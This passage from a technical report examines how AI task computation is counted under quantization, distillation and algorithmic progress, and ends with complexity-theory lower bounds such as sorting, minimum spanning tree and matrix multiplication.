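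| FP8 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| INT8 | 5 × 10¹⁴ or less | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.2 × 10¹⁸ |
| FP4 | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| INT4 | 5 × 10¹⁴ or less | 6.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.8 × 10¹⁷ | 5.5 × 10¹⁷ |

Going from BF16 to INT4 thus reduces the count by a factor of 1, 4, 16 or more than 100, depending on the counting method. Another research formula gives an intermediate factor because it includes the additions. *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023) counts each multiply-add as b₁b₂ + b₁ + b₂ + log₂(n) bit operations, where b₁ and b₂ are the two bit widths and n is the number of inputs to the layer. With 8,192 inputs, each multiply-add takes 301 bit operations at 16 bits and 37 at 4 bits, a reduction by a factor of about eight.

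Formulas based on both widths are also easy to misapply to W4A16. Entering the stored width of the weights gives a quarter of the count in the last column, although the chip multiplies two 16-bit numbers. The formulas were also designed for integer arithmetic, and *PikeLPN* (2024) finds that they miss much of the work in low-precision networks. The operations outside the matrices, which most counts ignore because they are few, can make up most of the work once the matrix work is small enough. The paper's revised measure includes them and counts a floating-point addition as six integer additions.

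### Accuracy at 8 and 4 bits

Lower-precision operations are only a saving if the model still does the task, and benchmark scores are the evidence on whether it does. Liu, Sun and colleagues tested reasoning models on five benchmarks: three of mathematics problems (AIME-120, MATH-500 and GSM8K), one of graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and one of programming (LiveCodeBench). The table shows the average score of four models that DeepSeek distilled into the Qwen architecture, and the change in percentage points with the best quantization method for each setting.

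| Model size | 16-bit score | 8 bits throughout | 4-bit KV cache | 4-bit weights | 3-bit weights | 4 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 48.7 | +1.0 | −1.3 | −1.4 | −10.7 | −10.3 |
| 7B | 63.3 | +0.9 | −1.7 | +0.6 | −4.5 | −10.4 |
| 14B | 71.9 | +1.0 | −0.1 | −1.6 | −2.8 | −4.5 |
| 32B | 74.5 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −0.8 | −3.2 | −2.3 |

"Throughout" means weights, activations and KV cache. The small gains are probably due to noise and to picking the best of several methods. There is no sign of a loss at 8 bits, and 4-bit weights cause little loss. Computing in 4 bits causes a substantial loss in the small models and less in the large ones.

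Average scores understate the losses on hard problems. With 4 bits throughout, the 32B model lost nothing on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems, but lost 4.2 points on AIME-120, a set of competition problems. How a model learned to reason may also affect the loss. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost 15 points on AIME-120, while the distilled model of the same size lost 10.

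Accuracy depends on the quantization method as well as the number of bits. With a 4-bit KV cache, the 7B model scored 61.6 with one method and 6.3 with another, because the second method handled a few very large values in the model's keys and values badly. In the same tests, MXFP4 lowered the 32B model's score by 12 points. Methods designed for the 4-bit floating-point formats have since improved on this. *Bridging the Gap Between Promise and Performance for Microscaling FP4 Quantization* (2025) reports that large models in MXFP4 or NVFP4 can keep 98 to 99 percent of their 16-bit accuracy, though on standard tests that don't call for long reasoning. A technique that helps one format may not help the other. When *MXFP4 for LLM Inference* (2026) gave MXFP4 an extra scale for the whole matrix, as NVFP4 has, average accuracy generally fell.

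Operators can also use quantization to run a larger model in the same memory. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tests, the 32B models with 3-bit weights used about as much memory as the 7B model in 16 bits and scored about 17 points higher on LiveCodeBench. The 32B models needed more than four times as many operations per token, all still performed in 16 bits.

### Does a quantized model write more?

If quantization makes a model reason for longer, the number of operations rises, even if each one uses fewer bits. Liu, Sun and colleagues found that answers stayed about the same length with 8 bits throughout, 4-bit weights or a 4-bit KV cache. Answers tended to get longer with 3-bit weights or 4 bits throughout, especially those from the smallest model.

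*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this pattern and investigated its cause. The scores and lengths below are averages over the same five benchmarks.

| Model | 16 bits | 3-bit weights (AWQ method) | 4 bits throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 48.5%, 11,200 tokens | 29.0%, 28,000 tokens | 38.2%, 15,000 tokens |
| Qwen 7B | 63.5%, 9,000 tokens | 57.3%, 11,000 tokens | 51.4%, 14,000 tokens |
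| Llama 8B | 61.3%, 9,600 tokens | 46.8%, 10,100 tokens | 54.4%, 10,200 tokens |
| Qwen 14B | 70.7%, 8,500 tokens | 66.7%, 9,700 tokens | 70.7%, 8,400 tokens |

With 4 bits throughout, the 14B model lost no points here but 4.5 in the earlier study with the same method, so differences of a few points are weak evidence. The effect is clearer in extreme cases, such as the 1.5B model with 3-bit weights. On MATH-500, it wrote 4.5 times as many tokens as the original, and its accuracy fell from 85.6 to 47.0 percent. The chip still multiplied in 16 bits, so the quantized model used several times as much arithmetic by any of the measures above.

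Much of the extra text came after the model had found the answer. Lotfi and colleagues used GPT-5 to help sort the 1.5B model's mistakes on MATH-500. The model had reached the right answer and then abandoned it in 19 of 72 mistakes with 16-bit weights, and in 139 of 265 with 3-bit weights. The researchers also gave both versions the same text and compared their probabilities for the next token. These differed most where the 16-bit model was already unsure. Words that often start a new line of reasoning, such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", were among those with the largest differences, while the probabilities of mathematical symbols hardly changed.

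Lotfi and colleagues then lowered the scores of 50 such words during decoding. This shortened the 1.5B model's reasoning by 12 to 23 percent on average, and accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. It also shortened the reasoning of the 16-bit models by 6 to 10 percent. The adjustment needs no retraining or extra passes, so the number of tokens a model uses on a problem depends partly on a setting the operator can change at any time.

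Crude quantization can make a model write until it reaches its token limit. Some newer models replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary of the text so far that they update with each token. *STEPQuant* (2026) stored this state at 4-bit precision in a Kimi model. With simple rounding, the model wrote an average of 63,400 tokens per AIME problem, close to the limit of 65,536, and solved almost none. With a method that protected the most sensitive parts of the state, its answers stayed roughly their normal length.

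Suppose that using 4 bits throughout lengthened every output in the twenty-call task by as much as it did for the 7B model, from 500 tokens to about 780. The operations in the weights term would rise by 12 percent without prefix caching and by 14 percent with perfect prefix caching. With attention included, the increases would be about 15 and 19 percent, because attention operations grow faster than the length of the text. If each operation were weighted by its bit width, the weights term would still fall by more than 70 percent, so whether the quantized run used more or less computation than the original would depend on the measure.

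### Models released in 4 bits

Some quantized models have no 16-bit original that anyone outside the developer can run. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights already in MXFP4, after training them to work in that format. NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) uses 4-bit matrix multiplication earlier, during the main stage of training.

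A server can expand MXFP4 weights to BF16 without changing their values, because each is an FP4 number times a power of two. The expansion therefore doesn't make the model more accurate. An H100 has to expand the weights because it can't multiply in FP4. A Blackwell chip can multiply the stored weights directly if the server also quantizes the activations, and the same model then takes a quarter of the bit-weighted count it takes in BF16. The published weights don't determine which of these is the normal way to run the model.

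In its estimate of the world's inference capacity, Epoch AI assumed that Kimi K2.6 runs with INT4 weights and an 8-bit KV cache. It calculated the time for operations on the weights at the chips' 4-bit speed and the time for attention at their 8-bit speed. But the chips are Blackwell GPUs, which support FP4 arithmetic but not INT4. A server that converted the weights to 8 or 16 bits would perform the same number of operations at half or a quarter of the assumed speed.

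A cap with a bit-weighted count would therefore have to specify whether it uses the bit width of the published weights or the width at which the chip multiplies them. If the standard were 16 bits for every model, an operator who ran gpt-oss in 4 bits would get credit for a fourfold saving over a version that OpenAI never published.

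## If a distilled model gives the same answer, was the computation saved or paid earlier?

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, and then uses the student to serve users. If a 7-billion-parameter student could finish the twenty-call task in the same number of calls as the 70-billion-parameter example model, the task would take 6.93 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs instead of 6.93 × 10¹⁶, a 90 percent reduction. But running the teacher and training the student also took computation, so distillation saves computation overall only if the student does enough tasks to make up for it.

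### Three ways to train a student

The oldest method uses the teacher's probabilities. At each position in a training text, both models give a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher gives "sat" 60 percent and "ran" 40 percent, while the student gives them 30 and 70. Training changes the student's weights to shrink the gap, which developers usually measure with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

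KL = sum over all tokens x of p(x) × ln(p(x) / q(x))

Here p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The sum is 0.19 in the example, and it reaches zero only when the two models assign the same probabilities. Storing a probability for every token in the vocabulary takes a lot of space, so Lambert and Luccioni (2026), in *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs*, kept only the teacher's 100 highest scores at each position.

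A developer can also train the student on the teacher's written answers. This requires only text, so it works even when the teacher's owner keeps the probabilities secret. With enough answers, this still trains the student to match those probabilities, because a teacher that gives "sat" a 60 percent probability will write "sat" about 60 times in 100.

In both methods, the student trains only on texts that the teacher wrote, which Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes as a weakness. If the trained student makes a mistake early in a text that the teacher never makes, it has to continue from a kind of text it has not seen, and it makes further errors. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher processes it in a single pass. If the student wrote "ran", to which it gave 70 percent and the teacher only 40, training makes "ran" less likely at that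 point, whereas "sat" would become more likely if the student had written that. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use this method. For agents, *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests a variant in which the student begins a task, the teacher takes over for a few steps, and the student trains on those steps.

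Whichever distillation method the developer uses, the student is a different function from the teacher. The teacher doesn't check the student's tokens the way the larger model checks guesses in speculative decoding, so the student can match the teacher only on a particular task or score.

### What a student saves

The clearest recent example of a student matching its teacher comes from particle physics, where models identify which kind of particle produced a spray of other particles. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) reports that the best student, with 181,000 parameters, performs as well as the best teacher while using a seventh of the operations. This result covers only one narrow task with a well-defined score.

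We can calculate the arithmetic per solved problem for the student language models that DeepSeek trained on answers from its R1 model. The scores and answer lengths below are Lotfi and colleagues' averages for the 16-bit models. The FLOPs come from the 2N rule and cover only the output tokens.

| Student | Problems solved | Tokens per answer | FLOPs per answer | FLOPs per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
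| 1.5B | 48.5% | 11,200 | 3.4 × 10¹³ | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| 7B | 63.5% | 9,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| 14B | 70.7% | 8,500 | 2.4 × 10¹⁴ | 3.4 × 10¹⁴ |

The smallest student needs a fifth as much arithmetic per solved problem as the largest. This ratio overstates its advantage, because it mostly solves the easier problems, and running it again may never solve the rest. The accuracy gap between smaller and larger students also widens on harder problems. On the AIME'24 competition problems, Thinking Machines Lab quotes scores of 55.5 percent for the 7B student and 69.7 percent for the 14B one.

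A student can also save arithmetic by writing less, even if it is no smaller than its teacher. LMSYS's *OPD Support in Miles* (2026) describes a student that learned shorter reasoning from a teacher of the same size without losing performance. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned the more concise reasoning of an 8-billion-parameter teacher. If a same-sized student halved its output in the twenty-call task, the weights term would fall by 11 percent without prefix caching and 13 percent with perfect caching.

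A weaker student may need more calls, but it can make many more and still use less arithmetic than the larger model. Without caching, and counting only the weights term, the 7B student could make 75 calls before matching the arithmetic the 70B model uses in 20. Including attention would lower the limit to about 55 calls for a student with 32 layers and a width of 4,096.

### Where students fall short

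Lambert and Luccioni distilled a 32-billion-parameter teacher, OLMo-2, into students of three sizes and compared them with models of the same sizes fine-tuned on the original datasets. The table shows each model's average share of the teacher's score on five benchmarks and the energy used by the whole process, including the teacher's part.

| Size | Fine-tuned on the original data | Trained on the teacher's probabilities | Trained on the teacher's answers |
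|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 69%, 7.0 kWh | 70%, 16.9 kWh | 71%, 16.7 kWh |
| 7B | 90%, 19.5 kWh | 78%, 28.4 kWh | 79%, 28.3 kWh |
| 13B | 99%, 34.6 kWh | 82%, 42.5 kWh | 85%, 40.7 kWh |

At 7B and 13B, distillation used more energy than training directly on the original datasets and produced worse models. But one of those datasets, OpenR1-Math-220k, contains solutions that DeepSeek-R1 generated, so the runs without distillation also relied on a teacher, and their energy totals don't include the energy that teacher used.

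Small student models have particular trouble with facts, because a model has to store a fact such as the year a university opened and can't work it out as it might a proof. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates of roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. At 2 bits, a 70B model has room for 140 billion bits and a 7B student for 14 billion. Li tested open models on factual questions of varying obscurity and found that, among 100 models with known release dates, newer ones recalled no more for their size than older ones. An agent with a search tool can look facts up, but processing the retrieved text takes more computation.

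Distillation can make a model worse at what it already does. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) used reasoning models as their own teachers, adding information such as the solution to the teacher's prompt. Accuracy on competition mathematics fell by up to 17 percent in relative terms. According to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks. A student that matches its teacher's benchmark score may therefore fall short of the teacher on an unusual twenty-call task.

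### When the training pays for itself

Let T be the FLOPs spent on making the student, and s the FLOPs it saves on each task. After n tasks the student has saved n × s, so it breaks even when

n = T / s

The teacher's own training doesn't belong in T if the alternative is to keep using that teacher, since both options need it.

Thinking Machines Lab gives enough figures to work out a case. It trained Qwen3-8B-Base in two stages: first on 400,000 prompts with answers that a 32-billion-parameter model had written, then with on-policy distillation. The first stage took 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs for the teacher and 3.8 × 10²⁰ for the student, and brought the student to 60 percent on AIME'24. The second took 8.4 × 10¹⁹ and 8.2 × 10¹⁹, and raised the score to 70 percent. (In the second stage the lab actually used an 8-billion-parameter teacher, which did slightly better, but it counted FLOPs as if the teacher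 had 32 billion.)

The total is 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. By the 2N rule, the student saves 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token compared with a 32-billion-parameter model. If both write 10,000 tokens per problem, the saving per problem, s, is 4.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and the savings match the total after 2.9 million problems. This applies only if the user is content with 70 percent accuracy.

The answer depends heavily on what T includes:

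| Work included in T | T in FLOPs | Problems needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| The on-policy stage only | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 350,000 |
| Both stages, with the teacher's written answers free | 5.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 million |
| Both stages in full | 1.4 × 10²¹ | 2.9 million |
| Both stages and the student's pretraining | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1 billion |

The last row assumes pretraining on 10 trillion tokens at 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, including the backward pass. Each row can be reasonable. Anyone can download the dataset of teacher answers and the base model, and a developer who does so uses no computation to make them. For ready-made expert answers, *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) likewise counts only the computation used to train on them. Thinking Machines Lab reports both versions when it compares on-policy distillation with training on more teacher answers.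 On-policy distillation needs 9 times less computation if the answers already exist and about 30 times less if the teacher has to generate them.

Several students can also share the computation spent on training one teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that when a teacher already exists or will train many students, distillation beats ordinary training up to a certain amount of computation. If a developer needs only one student and would have to train a teacher for it, training the small model directly is the better choice.

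Break-even also depends on the serving stack, because the stack changes s. Suppose the 7B student for the twenty-call task took the same 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs to make. Without prefix caching, it saves 6.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per task and breaks even after about 22,000 tasks. Perfect caching leaves much less arithmetic to save, so break-even rises to about 284,000 tasks. The saving shrinks further if the 70B model has to redo tasks the student fails. With 30 percent failures, it falls from 90 to 60 percent of the large model's arithmetic.

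Attieh, Mickus and colleagues (2026), in *Is Knowledge Distillation Actually Greener?*, measured a similar effect in the carbon emissions of distilled English-to-Icelandic translation models. One student with 16 million parameters broke even after 387 million translated tokens at a batch size of 256, and after 1.6 billion at a batch size of 16,000. Larger batches lower both models' emissions per token, which leaves less for the student to save. The 16-million-parameter students also produced worse translations than their teacher.

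Some students save as much compute as their training used much sooner. In *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way*, training a 0.6-billion-parameter agent for simulated household tasks took 1.24 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, 30 percent of it for running a 7.57-billion-parameter teacher. The student saves 1.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, so it offsets its training compute after about 9 million tokens, or up to 230 twenty-call tasks with perfect caching.

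*D-Skill* (2026) gives the student a document of lessons drawn from the teacher's work, without changing the student's weights. For spreadsheet tasks, writing the document cost $3.28. The student then cost 0.35 cents per task, 8.3 times less than the teacher, and closed 83 percent of the performance gap between them. At those prices, the document pays for itself after about 130 tasks.

So the computation was partly saved and partly done earlier, in a proportion that can't be determined from a single answer. When the first user queries a new student model, the savings on inference have not yet offset the large amount of computation used to create it. By the ten-millionth user they have long since done so, though the student performs the same operations to give the same answer. A cap that counted only inference would treat both users' queries alike and leave out the earlier computation, T.

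### The exchange rate between training and inference

Distillation is one of several ways to use more computation in training so that answering each question takes less. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) explains how DeepMind did this repeatedly with its Go program, AlphaGo Zero. A neural network suggested moves, and a search program called it thousands of times per turn to look ahead. DeepMind then trained the network to predict the moves the search had chosen, so that one pass through the network gave much of what had taken thousands, and repeated the cycle. Developers can also train a small model on far more data than would be optimal if only training computation mattered. Or they can do the reverse, using less computation in training and letting the model reason for longer.

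Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* quotes a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that each technique can save about one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) of compute in either training or inference by adding somewhat more than one order to the other. The amounts vary widely by technique. Training a small model on extra data saves at most 0.7 orders of magnitude of inference compute and adds 1.2 orders of training compute. Sampling many answers and keeping a correct one can save three orders of training compute by adding six of inference if checking answers takes little compute, but only one order by adding 1.45 if checking takes a lot.

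*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), written in August 2026 for a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses published benchmark results to examine whether longer reasoning could undo limits on training. To score 70 percent on GPQA-Diamond, the best models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOPs needed 1.6 million tokens, while those trained with about 10²⁵ needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires about 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, in line with Villalobos and Atkinson.

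Those two token counts, however, differ by a factor of 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. The difference in FLOPs is probably smaller, because a model trained with less computation is usually smaller and needs fewer FLOPs per token. If parameters grow with the square root of training computation, a common rule of thumb, the weaker model needs about a third as many FLOPs per token, and its total inference FLOPs are less than five times higher. Using one order of magnitude less training computation could then require well under one order of magnitude more inference computation.

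The rate varies by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much training. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of tool use in conversations, the smaller one gained more. In every period Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped rising beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training scored higher with the same number of tokens. Ord had suggested that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOPs might perform like one trained with 10²⁷ if it got 10,000 times the inference. The plateaus make that unlikely with current methods, though models released later could usually use more tokens before their scores levelled off.

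Within those limits, the best amount of inference per task depends on the number of tasks. Epoch AI gives the example of a company that uses 1 unit of computation for training and 100 for inference. If ten times as much training allows a tenfold cut in inference at the same quality, the company could use 10 units for each and reduce the total from 101 to 20. If quality depends on training computation T multiplied by inference per task c, the total for n tasks, T + n × c, is lowest for a given quality when the two terms are equal, so c should be inversely proportional to the square root of n. To keep the same quality, a company with 100 times as many tasks should use ten times as much computation for training and a tenth of the inference FLOPs per task.

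### How fast the computation for a fixed score falls

Better data, better architectures and distillation all reduce the computation needed to reach a given score. Researchers have measured this decline in parameters, FLOPs and money, and the results differ greatly.

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) tracks how many parameters an open model needs to match a reference model on five benchmarks. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate of the training FLOPs needed to reach a given level of capability. Nobody has a comparable series for inference FLOPs, because companies don't publish them. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore estimates algorithmic progress from the price of running a benchmark, after dividing out the falling price of hardware. It uses only open models, which many providers can sell,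 so that profit margins matter less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools an estimate of this kind with three based on training.

| What falls, for a fixed score | Source | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | *Densing Law of LLMs* | about 12 |
| Training FLOPs | Barnett | about 3 |
| Inference computation, inferred from prices | Gundlach and colleagues | about 3 |
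| Computation, pooled estimate | Tadepalli | 2.5 (range 1.5 to 7.5) |
| Price of running a benchmark | Gundlach and colleagues | 5 to 10 |
| Price of running a combined index of benchmarks | Ruiloba Portilla | 73 (median) |

The last figure depends heavily on how it is calculated. A weighted average of the same trends gives 32,000, but leaving out the lowest score level reduces that to 27. The parameter figure doesn't apply to factual recall, where Li found no significant improvement over time.

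The best available estimate for inference FLOPs is a factor of about three, but it is based on prices, so it can't distinguish running fewer operations from running each operation at a lower cost. It counts speculative decoding and larger batches as algorithmic progress, even though they lower a provider's costs without removing any arithmetic.

Token counts avoid that problem, but they don't show how much computation each token took. Epoch AI reports that scoring about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The price fell only threefold, because each token cost about three times as much. OpenAI doesn't disclose the size of either model, so the change in FLOPs could be larger or smaller than the change in tokens.

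If the factor of three is right, then after a little over two years a fixed cap on FLOPs per task would permit work that once needed ten times as many FLOPs. Meanwhile, the price of running the best models on benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 per year as models grew and reasoned for longer, according to Gundlach and colleagues.

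## Does a task have a computing cost of its own?

If the FLOPs needed to reach a given benchmark score fall threefold in a year, the earlier figure reflected the models of the time and wasn't a fixed property of the benchmark. There may still be a minimum that no software or training could get below. Computer scientists have looked for such minimums since the 1960s in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems need. They have proved some, but each holds only for a precisely stated problem and a stated set of permitted operations.

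A computing cost can belong to any of four things:

| What has the cost | What has to be fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A run | Everything, including the hardware and other users' requests | The executed count of one twenty-call task |
| A model and a text | The weights, the tokens and a counting formula | 2N FLOPs for each of 495,000 tokens |
| An algorithm | The procedure and the size of the input | Merge sort takes at most 8,977 comparisons for 1,000 items |
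| A problem | The permitted inputs and operations | Every method that sorts by comparing needs at least 8,530 for some list of 1,000 items |

Only the last row would be a computing cost of the task itself. But to a theorist, a problem is a whole set of inputs, usually infinite, with a right answer for each. Sorting any list is a problem, but sorting one particular list is not, because a program can simply print the sorted list without comparing anything. The twenty-call task is also a single case, and many of the tasks people give agents have no defined right answer.

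### Costs that no method can avoid

The sorting figure comes from a short proof. Suppose a program can learn about a list only by comparing two items at a time. A list of n items can arrive in n! orders (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and the program has to rearrange each of them differently. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can tell apart at most 2ᵏ orders. The program therefore needs

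k ≥ log₂(n!)

Sorting three items by comparing pairs can take three comparisons, because the items have six possible orders and two comparisons can distinguish only four. For 1,000 items, the worst case takes at least 8,530 comparisons. Merge sort, which repeatedly merges short sorted lists into longer ones, needs at most about 5 percent more.

No future discovery can lower this bound, but it applies only to programs that sort by comparing items. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, a program can count how often each mark occurs and write the marks out in order, without comparing any two of them. The bound also doesn't hold for every list. If the list is already in order, a program that checks for this first needs only 999 comparisons.

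Without such restrictions, theorists can prove little. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) considers circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates, and problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP needs a number of gates that grows faster than linearly with the length of the input. Code-breaking and scheduling may take a great deal of computation, but the proven minimum is hardly more than it takes to read the input.

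The minimum computation a task needs can also depend on the machine. One example is finding a hyperclique. If some groups of r points in a collection are linked, a hyperclique is a set of more than r points in which every group of r is linked. Amano proved in 2010 that circuits with a fixed number of layers need almost as much hardware as exhaustive search when r is large, and Chukhin extended the result to much larger hypercliques. But *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refuted many theorists' conjecture that ordinary algorithms couldn't do much better than exhaustive search either.

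### An optimal algorithm of unknown speed

Suppose a company wants to connect a group of towns by cable and knows the price of each of m possible links. The cheapest set of links that connects every town is called the minimum spanning tree. Around 2000, Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran designed an algorithm for finding it and proved that no other could be faster by more than a constant factor, even though they didn't know how fast their own algorithm was.

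Their algorithm breaks the network into pieces so small that it can quickly search every possible strategy for comparing prices and pick the best one. It solves each piece with that strategy and combines the results, which takes further time in proportion to m. Every algorithm that works by comparing prices needs at least as many comparisons as the best strategy, so this one is never far from the minimum. *Minimum Spanning Tree*, an entry in a list of open problems, describes the algorithm as "optimal, but its running time is unknown". The minimum was known to be at least proportional to m, but the best proven upper limit grew very slightly faster than m.

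In November 2026, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) showed in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* that a number of comparisons proportional to m is always enough. Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm had therefore been running in time proportional to m for a quarter of a century. The proof changed only what people knew about the cost.

The exact number of comparisons is still unknown. According to Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, the first explicit upper limit after the November proof was 944 comparisons per link. Bosagh Zadeh lowered it to 5.824 and proved that some large networks need more than 1.641. More is known about a few specific networks. If m links form a ring, the company only has to leave out the most expensive one, and finding it takes exactly m − 1 comparisons in the worst case. If six towns have all 15 possible links,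 some sets of prices require at least 16 comparisons. These figures count only comparisons and leave out all other work a computer would do, including unlimited study of the network's layout before the prices arrive.

### Problems with no best algorithm

In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no algorithm that is even roughly the best. For any computable amount of improvement, such as cutting t steps to log₂ t, there is a yes-or-no problem for which every program has a faster alternative that improves on it by at least that much, on all but a finite number of inputs. If one program takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps on some very large input, another takes at most 1,000 and a third at most about 10. No figure could therefore be called the computing cost of such a problem. The result holds for memory as well as time.

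Blum constructed these problems by going through the list of all possible programs and ensuring that no fast one solves the problem. Nobody has shown that an everyday problem behaves this way, and sorting by comparison does not. The finite set of exceptions could include every input that anyone will ever use, and there is no general method for finding the faster program. Blum's theorem therefore shows that some problems have no computing cost of their own, but it leaves open whether a particular task has one.

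A milder theorem applies to ordinary problems. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on tapes, one step at a time. If a machine with at least two tapes solves a problem in f(n) steps for an input of length n, then for any number c, another machine can solve it in at most f(n)/c + 2n + 3 steps. With f(n) = n², n = 1,000 and c = 100, the count falls from 1,000,000 to about 12,000. The new machine packs many old symbols into one new symbol, so each of its steps does more work.

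This wouldn't make a real computer cheaper to run, because richer steps need more circuitry. But it is one reason theorists usually ignore constant factors and study only how computing requirements grow with input size. Constant factors matter a great deal for a cap on FLOPs, because the cap is a specific number. In the example task, speculative decoding multiplied the decode arithmetic by 1.64 and 4-bit arithmetic cut the bit-weighted count to a quarter, but neither change would affect most theorems about growth.

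### Fewer operations for the same product

The 2N rule assumes that chips multiply matrices by the method taught in school. For two 2 × 2 matrices, this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to use seven. If the first matrix has rows (a, b) and (c, d), and the second has rows (e, f) and (g, h), the seven products are:

- P₁ = (a + d)(e + h)
- P₂ = (c + d)e
- P₃ = a(f − h)
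- P₄ = d(g − e)
- P₅ = (a + b)h
- P₆ = (c − a)(e + f)
- P₇ = (b − d)(g + h)

| Entry of the result | School method | Strassen's method |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | ae + bg | P₁ + P₄ − P₅ + P₇ |
| Top right | af + bh | P₃ + P₅ |
| Bottom left | ce + dg | P₂ + P₄ |
| Bottom right | cf + dh | P₁ − P₂ + P₃ + P₆ |

For example, P₃ + P₅ is af − ah + ah + bh, which leaves af + bh.

The method needs 18 additions and subtractions instead of four, so it saves no work on single numbers. But each letter can stand for a quarter of a large matrix. Multiplying two quarters takes far more work than adding them, and the program can split each quarter again. For matrices 8,192 numbers wide, one level of splitting saves about 12.5 percent of the FLOPs and five levels save 48 percent.

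In the twenty-call task without prefix caching, using one level of Strassen's method throughout prefill would lower the weights term from 6.93 × 10¹⁶ to about 6.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and five levels would lower it to about 3.7 × 10¹⁶. The method doesn't help when decoding a single token, because that multiplies a matrix by only one list of numbers. Serving software mostly keeps to the school method because Strassen's extra additions move more data through memory and its rounding errors are larger. The reference count would be the same whichever method the software used.

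Multiplying two n × n matrices takes roughly n^ω arithmetic operations for large n. The school method gives an upper bound of 3 on ω, and Strassen's gives 2.81. According to Li (2026), in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent*, the bound was 2.3755 in 1990 and had fallen only to 2.371177 before OpenAI proved in October 2026 that ω is at most 2.25. ω can't be below 2, since the result has n² entries to write down.

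OpenAI's proof didn't come with a usable method. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's mathematical results, notes that the proof is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size". *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) soon gave an explicit algorithm with the same exponent. But an exponent leaves out the constant factor, so it doesn't determine how many FLOPs it takes to multiply matrices of width 8,192.

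Attention also has faster methods in theory. The usual method compares every query with every key, so the number of operations grows with the square of the text's length. *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes attention to any chosen accuracy with an exponent below 2, which depends on how many numbers each query contains. With two or three numbers, the number of operations grows almost in proportion to the length. With 128, as in each attention head of Llama 3 70B, the exponent is 1.97. For a text of 39,000 tokens, that would reduce the operations by a factor of only 1.4, and other factors that the formula leaves out would probably outweigh the gain.

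### When a conjectured floor gives way

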